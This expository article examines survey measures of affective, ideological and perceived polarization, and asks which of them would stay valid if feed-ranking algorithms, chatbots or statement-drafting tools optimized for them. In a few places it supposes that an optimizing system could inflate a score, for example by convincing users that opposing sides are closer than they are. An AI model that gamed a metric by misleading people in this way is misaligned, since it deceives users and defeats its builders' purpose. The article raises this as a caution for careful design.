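# Which measures of depolarization survive being used as an optimization target

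## What is depolarization, and why might an AI system be told to produce it?

Political depolarization is a reduction in division between opposing political groups. Peacebuilders and social scientists have long tried to bring it about through dialogue, contact between groups and the correction of false beliefs about opponents. More recently, some of them have tried to build it into software, including chatbots, tools that help a group write a joint statement, and the algorithms that order posts in a social media feed. This software needs an optimization target, which is a number for it to improve. Division between citizens is not itself a number, so the builders have to choose a measurable proxy for it. The usual candidates come from survey research, which uses them to describe public opinion. Nobody designed them to remain accurate when a system adjusts itself over millions of interactions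 to improve them, and it is far from obvious which of them would.

### Opinions, feelings and perceptions

"Polarization" refers to several things that can change independently. *Political polarization and mental wellbeing* (Mahir, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes ideological polarization, a divergence in beliefs and policy positions, from affective polarization, which is hostility toward the other group combined with favoritism toward one's own. It treats perceived polarization, people's impression of how far apart the groups are, as another kind. In research on political parties, the groups are usually the in-party, which a respondent supports, and the out-party, which they oppose or like least.

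Suppose a town is arguing over how many of the 40 parking spaces on its main street to give up for a cycle lane. Drivers would on average give up 15 and cyclists want 25, so their opinions lie 10 spaces apart. But the drivers believe the cyclists want all 40, and the cyclists believe the drivers would give up none, so each side perceives a gap of 25. Affective polarization is the hostility between the two groups, which shows in whether a driver and a cyclist who live next door will lend each other a ladder. A compromise on 20 spaces might close the gap in opinions but leave the hostility. A published survey could correct each side's beliefs about the other without changing anyone's vote, and a street party might make the neighbours friendlier while everyone wants the same number of spaces as before.

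Mahir and colleagues use "perceived polarization" in two ways. In one place they write that it can be accurate or exaggerated, and in another they define it as overestimation. The difference matters when choosing a target. Overestimation can only be reduced until people's perceptions are accurate, but the perceived gap can keep shrinking past that point. A system told to shrink the perceived gap could therefore improve its score by convincing people that the two sides are closer than they really are.

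In practice, polarization of opinions and polarization of feelings can move in opposite directions. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) traced online political replies before and after the release of ChatGPT. The replies became more ideologically polarized, because they aligned more with the politics of the posts they answered, but also less hostile and less toxic, among both liberal and conservative commenters. These findings are about text, and a commenter who lets a chatbot draft the reply may still dislike the other side as much as before.

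Most of the evidence on polarization comes from the United States, where scholars still dispute how far policy disagreement drives partisan dislike. *Towards global equity in political polarization research* (2025) cites survey evidence from 53 countries that high affective polarization goes together with democratic backsliding, the gradual weakening of democratic institutions, while high ideological polarization does not. This correlation does not show which causes which. Many countries have no estimate of affective polarization.

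### Why agreement is usually not the aim

Depolarization could mean a fall in any of these quantities. Many designers of such systems, however, do not want less disagreement. In *The Algorithmic Management of Polarization and Violence on Social Media*, Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri (2023) borrow a distinction from peacebuilding between destructive conflict, in which opponents strip each other of dignity, and constructive conflict, in which they fight over issues while recognizing each other's right to fight. They argue that conflict helps societies change for the better and hold power to account, and that suppressing all conflict between political factions, whose goals are often incompatible, amounts to "authoritarian pacification". They also do not want platforms to have the power to judge who is right, and a system that aims at agreement has to decide, openly or not, whose position people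 should move toward.

In *Can social media help depolarize divided nations?* (Hendrix, 2021), Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, put the idea more plainly. He said that a bad argument leaves everyone worse off, while in a good one people learn where they disagree and keep their respect for themselves and each other.

Constructive conflict is harder to measure than agreement, which is fairly easy to count. A fall in dislike of the out-party is at best one sign of it, since people who have stopped caring about politics may show the same fall. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a large experiment with re-ranked social media feeds, measured it with existing survey measures of affective polarization, empathy between groups and support for political violence. Affective polarization fell slightly, but there was no significant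 effect on the other two, so whether conflict became more constructive depends on which measure is used.

### The systems that might optimize for it

A feed-ranking algorithm, or recommender system, scores the available posts for each user and shows the highest scorers first. Platforms base these scores largely on predicted engagement, such as clicks, comments, shares and watch time. Around the 2024 US presidential election, in a study with 9,386 participants, Stray and colleagues used a browser extension to test five alternatives to that ranking on Facebook, Reddit and X. One replaced ordinary political posts with ones that a language model judged valuable to both the average Republican and the average Democrat. This is a form of bridging, which means favoring content or statements that people on opposing sides both value. Bluesky users can now choose a similar feed, MySky, which ranks posts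 partly by whether they appear constructive, and posts that express anger or strong disagreement can count as constructive. *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) reports that MySky had more than 60,000 users by the end of August 2026.

Chatbots are a second candidate. Developers train them partly on feedback from raters or users, so that they more often give the kinds of answers people prefer. A developer could add another measure to that feedback, such as how much more warmly a user feels toward the out-party after a conversation. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) reports an experiment in which 500 participants talked for ten minutes about environmental policy with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model given a short prompt to answer as a typical member of the out-party. Participants' warmth toward the out-party then rose by 4.3 points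 on a feeling thermometer, a survey question that runs from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The experimenters used the thermometer only to measure the result, and a chatbot trained on thermometer readings could behave quite differently.

Tools that draft group statements already optimize something close to a depolarization score. The best known is the Habermas Machine. Members of a group write down their opinions on a question. One language model then drafts candidate group statements, and a second, the reward model, predicts how much each member would agree with each draft. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) explains that the machine turns these predictions into a ranking for each member and in effect holds a simulated election. According to *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026), the machine samples 16 drafts, keeps the winner, and repeats this until it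 has four winners, which the real members then rank. Members can write critiques, and the machine repeats the process to revise the statement.

Opinions depolarized in groups that used the Habermas Machine, as members moved toward a common position, but the machine optimizes for predicted endorsement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56 percent of participants preferred the machine's statements. It also cites the criticism that endorsement alone is a poor measure of deliberation, because participants need to be able to trace and contest how a statement represents them. One critic, Volpe, adds that Habermas himself never argued for steering deliberation toward consensus.

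### Stray's proposal and its warning

In *Designing Recommender Systems to Depolarize*, Stray (2021) argued that platforms should use survey measures of polarization. He considered three places to intervene: moderation, which decides what content is available; ranking, which decides who sees it; and the interface, including the choice of buttons. He was skeptical of the popular remedy of showing people more from the other side, because it makes polarization worse under some conditions and nobody had tested it at the scale of a real platform. He proposed monitoring polarization continuously, with the feeling thermometer as the obvious instrument (a separate section covers its faults). Platforms could use the readings to evaluate new features, and might eventually build them into the objective that the ranking algorithm maximizes.

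He described that last step more concretely to Hendrix. A model would predict how showing a particular item to a particular person changes polarization, and the ranking would optimize for that prediction. A simple version could rank each post by *E* − *λP*, where *E* is predicted engagement, *P* is the predicted rise in polarization and *λ* is the weight the platform gives to avoiding that rise. When *λ* is zero, the formula ranks posts by predicted engagement alone. As *λ* grows, the ranking more strongly favors posts with a low *P*, including any that score low only because the platform's measure of polarization is flawed.

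Stray called the prospect "kind of a scary thought", but he believed it might prove necessary, because stoking division is an effective way to get engagement, and an algorithm that maximizes engagement can learn to do it without anyone intending it. The published version of *Designing recommender systems to depolarize* also warns that using any metric as an optimization target may have harmful consequences. Two years later, Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri were more cautious. They wrote that an imperfect metric can help as long as it is "not used strongly as a model objective", but they did not specify how strongly it could be used.

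Monitoring alone is less risky, and outsiders can do some of it. Build Up's *The Polarization Footprint Methodology* ranks platforms without surveys, using the affective polarization visible in their content and in relationships between users. This measures what people express on a platform, which may differ from what they feel.

Results from one country may also not hold in another. Stray cited two experiments in which researchers asked people to stop using Facebook. In the United States, an index of how far apart people stood on issues fell slightly. In Bosnia and Herzegovina, during a week of genocide remembrance, people who stayed off Facebook became more polarized, apparently because their offline circles were more uniform than their online ones. A platform that tuned its ranking on American surveys therefore could not assume that the same ranking would reduce polarization in other countries.

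Stray's warning is an instance of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a good measure to become less accurate once people or machines treat it as a goal. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* says that making a metric a goal or incentive "changes its meaning".

### Four questions for any measure

Anyone who wants to use a measure of depolarization as a target needs answers to four questions.

1. **Does the score move only when the attitude moves?** A common score for affective polarization subtracts warmth toward the out-party from warmth toward the in-party. Someone who rates the two at 20 and 80 has a gap of 60. If that person sours on the in-party and rates it 60, the gap falls to 40 with no gain for the opponents. This is not hypothetical. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), people who talked with a chatbot that shared their party but disagreed with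 them became less polarized, mainly because they felt less warm toward their own side. To inflate a score is to improve it without a matching change in attitudes or behavior, and some scores make that much easier than others.

2. **Does the change last?** Durability is how much of an effect remains when researchers measure people again days, weeks or months later. A target that uses only the reading taken right after a conversation gives a passing good mood the same credit as a lasting change of heart.

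3. **Does behavior follow?** The reason to reduce hostility is usually some downstream outcome, such as fair treatment of opponents or respect for their rights. A person can report warmer feelings and still refuse to hire someone from the other party.

4. **Does the answer stay the same when a system is pushing on the score?** Most evidence on the other three questions comes from interventions by people who wanted to reduce hostility and picked methods they thought would do so. An optimization process has no such preference and will settle on whatever raises the score most cheaply. One safeguard is a held-out measure, an outcome that the system never trains on and that its builders use only to check it.

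### Statistical terms

The standard deviation describes how widely scores spread around their average. To compute it, take each person's distance from the average, square it, average the squares and take the square root. If thermometer ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25 points, about two-thirds of people fall within 25 points of the average. Cohen's *d* expresses an effect in these units:

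*d* = (average of one group − average of the other) / standard deviation

By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The 4.3-point rise in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* corresponds to a *d* of 0.37, which implies a standard deviation of about 12 points. When researchers measure the same people twice, they can divide the average change by the spread of the ratings or of the changes. The spread of the changes is often smaller, which makes *d* larger, so it is worth checking the denominator before comparing two studies.

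Stray and colleagues report a fall of 0.027 standard deviations in an index of affective polarization, and a fall of 1.5 points in the thermometer gap. The index also includes how comfortable people are with friends from the other party, so the two figures are not the same result in different units. They equate the 1.5 points with about two and a half years of rising polarization in the United States. The chatbot experiment's 4.3 points was similarly compared to eight years. These comparisons describe only the size of a change, not how long it lasts.

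In a randomized experiment, chance decides who receives the treatment and who joins a control group that doesn't. Stray and colleagues' control group kept each platform's default ranking. Both groups lived through the same election, so a difference in how their attitudes changed suggests that the algorithms had an effect. The chatbot's 4.3-point rise, by contrast, is the difference between the same people's answers before and after a conversation. Some of it could come from answering the question twice or from guessing what the experimenters hoped to see.

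Stray and colleagues preregistered ten primary outcomes, meaning they filed the outcomes and their planned analysis before seeing the results. Three of the ten showed statistically significant effects. A result usually counts as significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5 percent of the time. With ten independent tests and no real effects, the probability of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent, so a reader needs to know about the other seven outcomes too.

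## How is affective polarization measured, and what do the scales capture?

Researchers measure affective polarization mostly by asking people how they feel about political parties and their supporters. The questions fall into four groups: feeling thermometers, ratings of character traits, questions about trust, and questions about social distance, such as whether a parent would mind a child marrying someone from the other party. These measures can give quite different results. For example, many Americans who rate the other party's supporters very coldly have no strong wish to avoid them.

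### The questions and their wording

The most widely used measure is the feeling thermometer, which the American National Election Studies (ANES), an academic survey of American voters, has included since 1970. Fiorina (2024) reprints the instructions in *What About Affective Polarization?* A rating above 50 means that the respondent feels "favorable and warm", a rating below 50 means that they "don't care too much for that person", and 50 means neither. Fiorina, a political scientist who once sat on the survey's board, thinks his colleagues read far too much into low ratings when they call them hatred or loathing. As an example, he suspects that his wife would rate him at 20 on some days, but doubts that she would loathe him on those days.

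Surveys in other countries often use a shorter scale. The Comparative Study of Electoral Systems, a collection of election surveys from around the world, asks people to rate each party from 0 (strongly dislike) to 10 (strongly like). A large Dutch panel asks its members how "sympathetic" they find each party. Researchers generally treat these questions as versions of the thermometer.

For trait questions, respondents rate how well words such as "patriotic", "open-minded", "selfish" or "hypocritical" describe the members of a party. Researchers reverse the scores for the unflattering words, then average the scores for all the words.

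Surveys commonly measure trust by asking how often respondents can trust the other party to do what is right for the country. Petherick observes in *Measuring Trust in Affectively Polarized Societies* that definitions of affective polarization often mention distrust, but researchers have put far more effort into measuring dislike. Low trust is also harder to interpret than a cold rating, because someone who thinks the other party's tax policy would ruin the country has reason to distrust it, however they feel about its supporters.

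Social-distance questions ask how comfortable respondents would be with a friend or neighbor from the other party, or how upset they would be if their child married someone from that party. In one of the field's best-known results, about 5 percent of American parents said in 1960 that such a marriage would upset them, and between a fifth and roughly a quarter said so fifty years later.

### The gap between two ratings

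Most American studies turn a person's thermometer ratings into a single score by subtraction:

gap = warmth toward the in-party − warmth toward the out-party

Tyler and Iyengar (2023), in *Testing the Robustness of the ANES Feeling Thermometer Indicators of Affective Polarization*, report that the average gap between in-party and out-party ratings in the ANES grew from 24 degrees in 1980 to 51 in 2020. The gap grew because partisans rated the out-party more coldly, while their ratings of the in-party hardly changed. The share of partisans who gave the out-party a zero rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 40 percent in 2020. People who already answer zero cannot give a lower rating, so the question cannot detect whether their feelings harden further.

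Subtracting one party's rating from the other's discards information about how high or low both ratings are. Suppose one voter rates their own party at 90 and the other party at 50, and a second voter rates them at 45 and 5. Both have a gap of 40, but the first is devoted to their own party and neutral about the other, while the second is unimpressed by their own party and can't stand the other. Most people who worry about polarization would worry only about the second voter.

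For this reason some researchers drop the in-party rating. Bankert and Zingher (2026), in *Partisan Hearts, Polarized Minds?*, argue that polarization is less of a concern when it consists mostly of fondness for one's own side than when it consists of hostility. In an August 2024 survey of 1,003 Americans, they also found only a weak correlation between the strength of people's attachment to their party and their hostility to the other one. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship, and its square is the share of variation that the two quantities have in common. On the usual three-step measure of partisan strength, the correlations with hostility were between 0.11 and 0.15, so the two shared at most about 2 percent of their variation. Careless answers may partly explain why the correlations were so low. With a more detailed scale of partisan identity, the correlation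 with thermometer ratings was 0.04, but it rose to 0.17 among respondents who had taken longer than average over an unrelated question.

*Love, Loathing or Both* (Grünewald, Buntfuß and Leininger) likewise treats feelings toward one's own group and the other group as distinct concepts, which makes a combined score hard to interpret. The review *Affective polarization in Europe* suggests that researchers could often measure only hostility toward other parties, which is also easier.

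### Countries with many parties

Subtraction works in the United States because nearly everyone has one obvious out-party. A Dutch voter in early 2021 had thirteen parties in parliament and might have liked three of them. *Appraising Measurements of Affective Polarisation in Multiparty Systems*, which compares Belgium and the Netherlands, identifies the presence of multiple parties as one of two main difficulties in using the American measures in Europe. The other is checking that the measures remain valid in such different political settings.

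The usual solution is to measure how widely a person's ratings spread across all the parties. Kasper, Schumacher and Bakker (2025), in *Establishing the construct and predictive validity of brief measures of affective polarization*, use a version that the political scientist Markus Wagner introduced in 2021. It starts with the person's average rating, in which each party counts in proportion to its share of the vote:

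*m* = Σ (*v*ₚ × *r*ₚ)

Here *r*ₚ is the rating of party *p*, *v*ₚ is its vote share, and Σ means adding up over all the parties. The spread is then a weighted standard deviation around that average:

spread = √ Σ *v*ₚ(*r*ₚ − *m*)²

If three parties have 50, 30 and 20 percent of the vote, and a voter rates them 8, 3 and 3 on the ten-point scale, the voter's weighted average rating is 5.5. Each rating is 2.5 points from that average, so the spread is 2.5. A voter who rates all three parties at 1 has a spread of zero, as does a voter who rates them all at 9. The formula therefore counts someone who despises every party as unpolarized. That is defensible if polarization means taking sides, but the spread doesn't measure how much hostility there is.

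Wagner's reason for weighting parties by vote share was that disliking a large competitor matters more than disliking a fringe party. But the weights can change a voter's score even when the voter's feelings stay the same. Suppose a voter gives two mainstream parties a 6 and a radical party a 0. If the radical party has 5 percent of the vote, the spread is about 1.3. If it grows to 20 percent at the next election, the same ratings produce a spread of 2.4. An unweighted spread avoids this problem, but it gives a tiny party as much influence on the score as a governing party. Another option is to measure the average distance between a voter's rating of their favorite party and their ratings of the others, which is closer to the American idea of a single in-party.

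Many surveys ask people to rate only a few parties because rating all of them is tedious. Kasper and colleagues tested how this changes affective polarization scores with data on 66,880 people, first in the Netherlands and then across 39 countries. For each Dutch respondent, they computed the score from every combination of parties and compared it with the score from all thirteen. They regarded a correlation of 0.80 as acceptable. Combinations of three parties averaged only 0.52. Combinations of five averaged 0.70, but ranged from 0.36 to 0.95 depending on which parties were included. The best short versions used large parties with diverse ideologies. In most of the other countries, which had fewer parties to rate, three or four well-chosen ones could be enough.

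This is useful to anyone designing a survey, but it shows only that a good short version reproduces the long one, and provides little evidence about whether the long one measures hostility. Gidron, Sheffer and Mor (2022) examined that question in *Validating the feeling thermometer as a measure of partisan affect*, using a panel of Israelis surveyed through the 2019–2020 elections. Thermometer ratings correlated with a preference for social distance and with discrimination in money games (covered in a later section).

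### How closely the instruments agree

*What Do We Measure When We Measure Affective Polarization?* (2019), by the political scientists James Druckman and Matthew Levendusky, examines whether the four kinds of question are interchangeable. Thermometer, trait and trust ratings correlated highly with one another, so a person who was cold toward the other party also tended to distrust it and think badly of its members' character. Social-distance answers correlated less strongly with the other three measures.

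Bankert and Zingher found much the same in 2024. Their thermometer and trait ratings of the out-party correlated at 0.62 (38 percent shared variation), while social distance correlated with each of them at less than 0.30 (less than 9 percent). The averages also differed. Partisans gave the other side's supporters an average of 24 degrees on the thermometer and 0.66 on the trait ratings, where 1 is the most negative. Social distance, scaled the same way, averaged only 0.36.

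One explanation is that people judge a group when they answer thermometer, trait and trust questions, but consider what they would accept in their own lives when they answer social-distance questions. Accepting a neighbor depends on much besides politics. Even in marriage, politics seems to matter little compared with other qualities. Fiorina cites a 1939 survey in which Americans ranked eighteen qualities in a spouse. A similar political background came last, and by 2013 it had risen one place.

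Another explanation is that social-distance questions pick up dislikes unrelated to the other party. *(Mis-)Estimating Affective Polarization* (Druckman, Klar and colleagues, 2020) cites a finding that 40 percent of people were unhappy at the thought of working with a colleague who talks about politics, even when the colleague agreed with them. Some parents who object to a son-in-law from the other party may just want to avoid talking about politics.

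People may also not mean their answers. The political scientist Eitan Hersh asked people in eight northeastern states the marriage question and got answers roughly in line with the national ones: 19 percent would be upset by a Democrat and 32 percent by a Republican. When he asked baseball fans about a child marrying a fan of a rival team, 17 to 20 percent said they would be upset. Hersh concluded that both groups were offering "a lot of hot air". Fiorina agrees. I think the comparison seriously weakens literal readings of the marriage question, but it casts less doubt on the trend, because Americans also had rival baseball teams in 1960, when hardly any of them objected to a son-in-law from the other party.

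### Whom people picture when they rate a party

"The Republican Party" in a survey question could mean its senators, its activists or its ordinary voters. Druckman and Levendusky found that people answering questions about the other party have its politicians in mind more than its voters, and that they dislike both but dislike the politicians considerably more. Ratings of "the party" are therefore a poor guide to how neighbors from different parties get along.

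Specifying voters doesn't fully solve the problem, because people may picture unusual voters. Druckman and colleagues tested this in the summer of 2019 with an online experiment in three waves, about a week apart. The first wave recorded the party and background of 5,191 American adults. In the second, 4,076 of them answered thermometer, trait, trust and social-distance questions about the two parties' supporters. The survey told everyone that the questions were about ordinary people, but it randomly varied whether it described them as moderate, described them as strongly liberal or conservative, or gave no ideology. It also varied how often it said they talked about politics. In the third wave, respondents reported their own ideology and political habits, so the researchers could compare the supporters people imagined with real ones.

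Respondents overestimated how extreme and how politically engaged the other side was. When the description of someone on the other side left these details out, they pictured someone close to an activist and reported a lot of hostility. Hostility fell sharply when the description specified a moderate who rarely talks politics, and many respondents were closer to indifferent. Misjudging engagement mattered more than misjudging ideology.

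Whether this makes the usual figures wrong is partly a matter of definition. Druckman and colleagues accept that the hostility is real, in the sense that people believe they are rating a typical opponent. But it is directed at a minority of the other party. A rating can therefore rise because a person pictures a neighbor instead of an activist, even if their feelings about both stay the same.

In Israel, however, Gidron and colleagues analyzed people's own words as well as their ratings, and concluded that the thermometer does reflect feelings about a party's supporters. The American result may therefore not hold in every country, and researchers who compare countries could be comparing feelings about politicians in one with feelings about voters in another.

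### Does the main American survey overstate hostility?

Because so much of the American evidence comes from the ANES, a flaw in that survey would affect most of the field. The survey takes about an hour in each of two waves and is nearly all about politics, which could attract unusually partisan people or make respondents feel more partisan. Tyler and Iyengar, who have both worked with the ANES, Iyengar as a principal investigator, tested for these problems by comparing it with the General Social Survey, a respected survey of American life with much less political content.

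The ANES did have too many strong partisans, but this made little difference. When Tyler and Iyengar reweighted it to match the partisan mix in the General Social Survey, the gap's rise from 1978 to 2020 shrank only from 30.9 degrees to 29.3. They also checked whether strong partisans in the ANES were more hostile than those elsewhere. In the winter of 2020–21, 1,164 people from the General Social Survey answered the ANES post-election questionnaire, including its thermometers for Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Both strong and weaker partisans had gaps similar to those of their counterparts in the ANES.

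An experiment with 1,000 people in May 2022 tested the effect of asking political questions before the thermometers. Half the participants first answered about 40 questions on candidates, parties and policies, while the other half answered questions about their phones, hobbies and tastes in food and drink. The political questions did not widen the gap. It was an estimated 2.7 degrees narrower in the group that answered them, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero.

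The measured gap also depends on how people take the survey. Until 2012, an interviewer visited every respondent. In 2012 and 2016, some people answered in person and others online, and the average gap was 7.9 and 8.8 degrees wider online, respectively. The pandemic ended the visits in 2020. The increase across the whole series therefore reflects both growing hostility and a growing share of online answers. Tyler and Iyengar estimated what the people interviewed in person in 2016 would have answered in 2020, and put the rise since 1980 at 18.9 degrees instead of 27.1. About 30 percent of the apparent increase may come from the switch to online answers.

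Nobody knows whether people answer more honestly online or face to face. They may exaggerate their hostility online, or they may tone it down for an interviewer in person. Fiorina writes that he knows of no findings that suggest surveys understate affective polarization, but politeness toward an interviewer could plausibly have that effect. Tyler and Iyengar say that settling the question would require some measure of behavior.

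An effect of eight or nine degrees is large for this field, more than five times the 1.5-point reduction that Stray and colleagues achieved by re-ranking social media feeds. It doesn't undermine their result, because their treatment and control groups took the survey in the same way, but it can easily make comparisons between an online survey and an older in-person one misleading.

### What thermometers leave out

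Psychologists often describe a feeling by its valence (how pleasant or unpleasant it is) and its arousal (how intense or activating it is). Anger and sadness are both unpleasant, but anger is much more likely to lead someone to protest. In *Beyond Valence*, Kasper, Bakker and colleagues (2025) asked which of these qualities the thermometer captures. They surveyed about 1,000 people in each of three countries, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States. Dutch and British respondents rated how negative or positive their feelings toward each party were and, separately, how mild or intense they were, both from 0 to 10. American respondents answered similar questions on scales from 0 to 100.

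Answers to a standard like–dislike question in the Dutch survey correlated with the negative-to-positive ratings at 0.90. So the thermometer measures valence, but it captures intensity poorly, particularly among people who dislike a party. People who liked a party tended to feel strongly about it, but among those who gave it equally low ratings, some felt intense dislike and others felt very little. Across the three countries, the spread of a person's likes and dislikes shared only 3 to 8 percent of its variation with the average intensity of their feelings.

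Intensity also helped to predict political participation beyond what the thermometer could. In the Netherlands, people with more intense feelings took part in more political activities, such as protests and petitions, while the spread of their ratings made no clear difference after controlling for intensity. In the United Kingdom, both predicted participation, but intensity was the stronger predictor. These are correlations from single surveys, and intensity rests on one question per party, so I would not conclude that intense feelings cause participation. People who follow politics closely may have more to feel strongly about. Still, a thermometer would not detect fading anger in a voter who is losing interest in politics but keeps rating the other party at 20, which can happen.

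Asking about specific emotions may not add much. When British respondents rated their anger, fear and disappointment toward the parties, the three emotions had nearly the same combination of valence and arousal. People may not distinguish them well when they think about a party.

Fiorina has a more basic objection: he doubts that anyone has shown that the thermometer measures feeling rather than disagreement. Disgust at Trump's conduct and opposition to his policies could produce the same low rating. American voters now see much larger differences between the parties than they did in the 1980s, which Fiorina considers accurate, and people tend to like others less when they disagree with them more. On this view, part of the long decline in out-party ratings reflects ideological polarization. The 0.90 correlation doesn't resolve the objection, because it is between two questions that both ask,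 in slightly different words, how someone feels about a party, and a policy disagreement would lower the answers to both.

### Comparing people, countries and years

*Measuring affective polarization* (2026), by the same team as *(Mis-)Estimating Affective Polarization*, reviews nearly fifteen years of research and concludes that significant uncertainty remains about how best to measure the concept. It finds that seemingly harmless choices can change the results substantially, including whom people rate, whether the question is about liking or moral judgment, and whether an interviewer is present. The political situation, including which party holds power, also matters. The review recommends matching the measure to the research question and does not name a single best instrument. For instance, a study of whether neighbors get along would do better to ask about ordinary voters than about "the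 Democratic Party".

Even a well-chosen question leaves a problem, which is that people use scales differently. The ANES instructions explain what 0, 50 and 100 mean, more or less, but nobody can check that one person's 30 is as cold as another's. A simple model shows what this does to the scores. Suppose each person converts a feeling into a rating like this:

rating = *a* + *b* × feeling

Here *a* shifts all of a person's ratings up or down, and *b* is how much of the scale they use. If three people have identical feelings, 80 degrees for their own party and 20 for the other, their answers can still differ. The first reports 80 and 20, a gap of 60. The second adds ten degrees to everything and reports 90 and 30, which is still a gap of 60. The third stays near the middle (*a* = 25, *b* = 0.5) and reports 65 and 35, a gap of only 30.

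Subtracting the out-party rating from the in-party rating cancels out a respondent's tendency to rate everyone warmly, as long as neither rating hits the end of the scale. Critics of this gap measure tend to overlook that advantage. The subtraction does not cancel out a tendency to avoid extreme ratings. A rating of the out-party alone avoids mixing affection for one party with hostility toward the other, but a respondent who adds ten degrees to every rating will look ten degrees friendlier than someone with the same feelings who doesn't. Neither score is reliable for ranking individuals, and comparisons between countries are riskier still because question wording, language and local habits of answering vary.

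Measuring the same people twice helps because they mostly use the scale the same way in both surveys. The direction of a change is then fairly trustworthy, though its size still depends on how much of the scale each person uses. Over decades, the way people use the scale may shift. Partisans may have become more willing to rate the other party zero out of loyalty to their own. Fiorina cites experiments on factual questions, such as whether inflation rose under Ronald Reagan, in which nearly half of the partisan errors disappeared when researchers paid for correct answers. This method won't work on a feeling thermometer because researchers have no correct answer to compare a person's rating with.

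A randomized experiment balances out most differences in how people use the rating scale, because both groups contain a similar mix of raters who are generous, cautious or prone to exaggerate. But if the treatment changes how people use the scale, for instance by making them embarrassed to give a zero, the ratings will rise even if their dislike hasn't changed.

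## How are perceived polarization and mutual understanding measured?

Measures of perceived polarization compare what people believe about the other side with what that side says about itself. Unlike a feeling, such a belief can usually be checked for accuracy. If Democrats think that most Republicans want to ban abortion outright, for example, researchers can ask Republicans. "Mutual understanding" is harder to define because researchers use "understanding" to mean several different things, some of which involve no check for accuracy.

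### The perceived gap and the real one

Researchers usually ask supporters of both parties where they stand and where they think typical supporters of each party stand, then subtract the real gap between the parties from the perceived one. The difference is often called false polarization. *How the manner in which data is visualized affects and corrects (mis)perceptions* also applies the term to overestimates of how consistent people's political views are.

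In one of the best-known examples, published in 2016, the political scientists Matthew Levendusky and Neil Malhotra surveyed 510 randomly selected Americans using a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative. Pacific Standard's *(Mis)perceiving Political Polarization* reported that Democrats placed themselves at about 3.4 on average and Republicans at about 4.5. But people placed typical Democrats at about 2.9 and typical Republicans at about 5.1.

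real gap = 4.5 − 3.4 = 1.1

perceived gap = 5.1 − 2.9 = 2.2

false polarization = 2.2 − 1.1 = 1.1

People thought the parties were twice as far apart as they were. Most of the error was about the other party. Democrats placed typical Republicans nearly a point too far to the right, but were only slightly wrong about fellow Democrats.

A score of zero on this measure does not mean that someone is well informed. A person who places Democrats at 2.0 and Republicans at 3.1 perceives a gap of 1.1, which is exactly right, even though both placements are 1.4 points too far to the left. Errors can also cancel out across people, if half of them think the other party a point too extreme and half think it a point too moderate. The absolute error avoids both problems:

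error = | believed position − real position |

This would also be a safer target than the perceived gap, because the absolute error starts to grow again once beliefs pass the truth.

"Perceived polarization" sometimes means the much vaguer impression that the political climate is polarized, as in *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side* (Casas, Menchen-Trevino and Wojcieszak, 2022). The researchers had 639 Americans read political articles from extreme outlets on the opposing side, such as Breitbart for liberals and Mother Jones for conservatives, every other day for twelve days. The reading did not change how polarized the climate seemed to them. A change in this measure would be hard to interpret anyway, since someone who thinks American politics is polarized may well be right.

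### What people think the other side thinks of them

Researchers measure meta-perceptions similarly. They ask Republicans how much Democrats dislike something Republicans have done, ask Democrats how much they dislike it, and take the difference between the two averages.

Lees and Cikara (2019), in *Inaccurate group meta-perceptions drive negative out-group attributions in competitive contexts*, ran seven experiments and a survey with 4,282 participants in total. They used short scenarios in which one party tries to change a rule at the other's expense, for example by forcing a sitting governor from the other party to disclose their taxes. In the first experiment, some of the 408 participants read that the other party was doing this and rated how much they disliked it, opposed it and found it politically unacceptable. The rest read that their own party was doing it and predicted how members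 of the other party would rate it. The predictions were much more negative than the actual ratings on all three scales, and Democrats and Republicans exaggerated to about the same degree. A later experiment found the same result with 536 people matched to the American population on age, gender, ethnicity, education and income.

Moore-Berg, Ankori-Karlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *Exaggerated meta-perceptions predict intergroup hostility between American political partisans*, surveyed a representative sample of 1,056 Americans and found a similar mistake about general dislike. The two parties disliked and dehumanized each other about equally, but each overestimated how much the other disliked and dehumanized it.

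In *Correcting inaccurate metaperceptions reduces Americans’ support for partisan violence*, Mernyk, Pink and colleagues (2022) asked partisans how much they supported political violence and how willing they were to take part in it, then asked them to guess how the average member of the other party had answered. The guesses were 245 to 442 percent higher than the real answers, or about three and a half to five and a half times as high.

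*Intergroup Meta-Respect Perceptions in a Context of Conflict* describes similar evidence from outside the United States, where large majorities of both Jews and Arabs opposed violence, but each group thought the other was much less opposed to it. But groups don't always exaggerate. When Lees and Cikara replaced the parties with men and women, in scenarios such as opening a single-gender school choir to everyone, women overestimated how negatively men would react. Men's predictions about women were not significantly off, mainly because women really were more upset by the changes.

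### How much of the exaggeration is an artifact?

Survey respondents may give a wrong answer because they hold a false belief, but also because they clicked without reading, are bad with numbers, or wanted to insult the other party.

Careless answers distort an average most when the true value is near the end of the scale. Almost all partisans reject political violence, so nearly any error about it will be an overestimate, including the errors of people who click at random. Suppose the true average is 10 on a scale from 0 to 100, random clickers average 50, and everyone else answers perfectly. To make the average guess 245 percent too high, 61 percent of the sample would have to click at random, which is implausible. If the true average is 5, 27 percent is enough, which is more plausible. In Lees and Cikara's sample of the general population, 364 people failed a simple question about which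 party had acted in the scenario, while 536 passed and completed the study. Lees and Cikara excluded those who failed, so this kind of inattention can't explain their results, but it could inflate the results of surveys with weaker checks.

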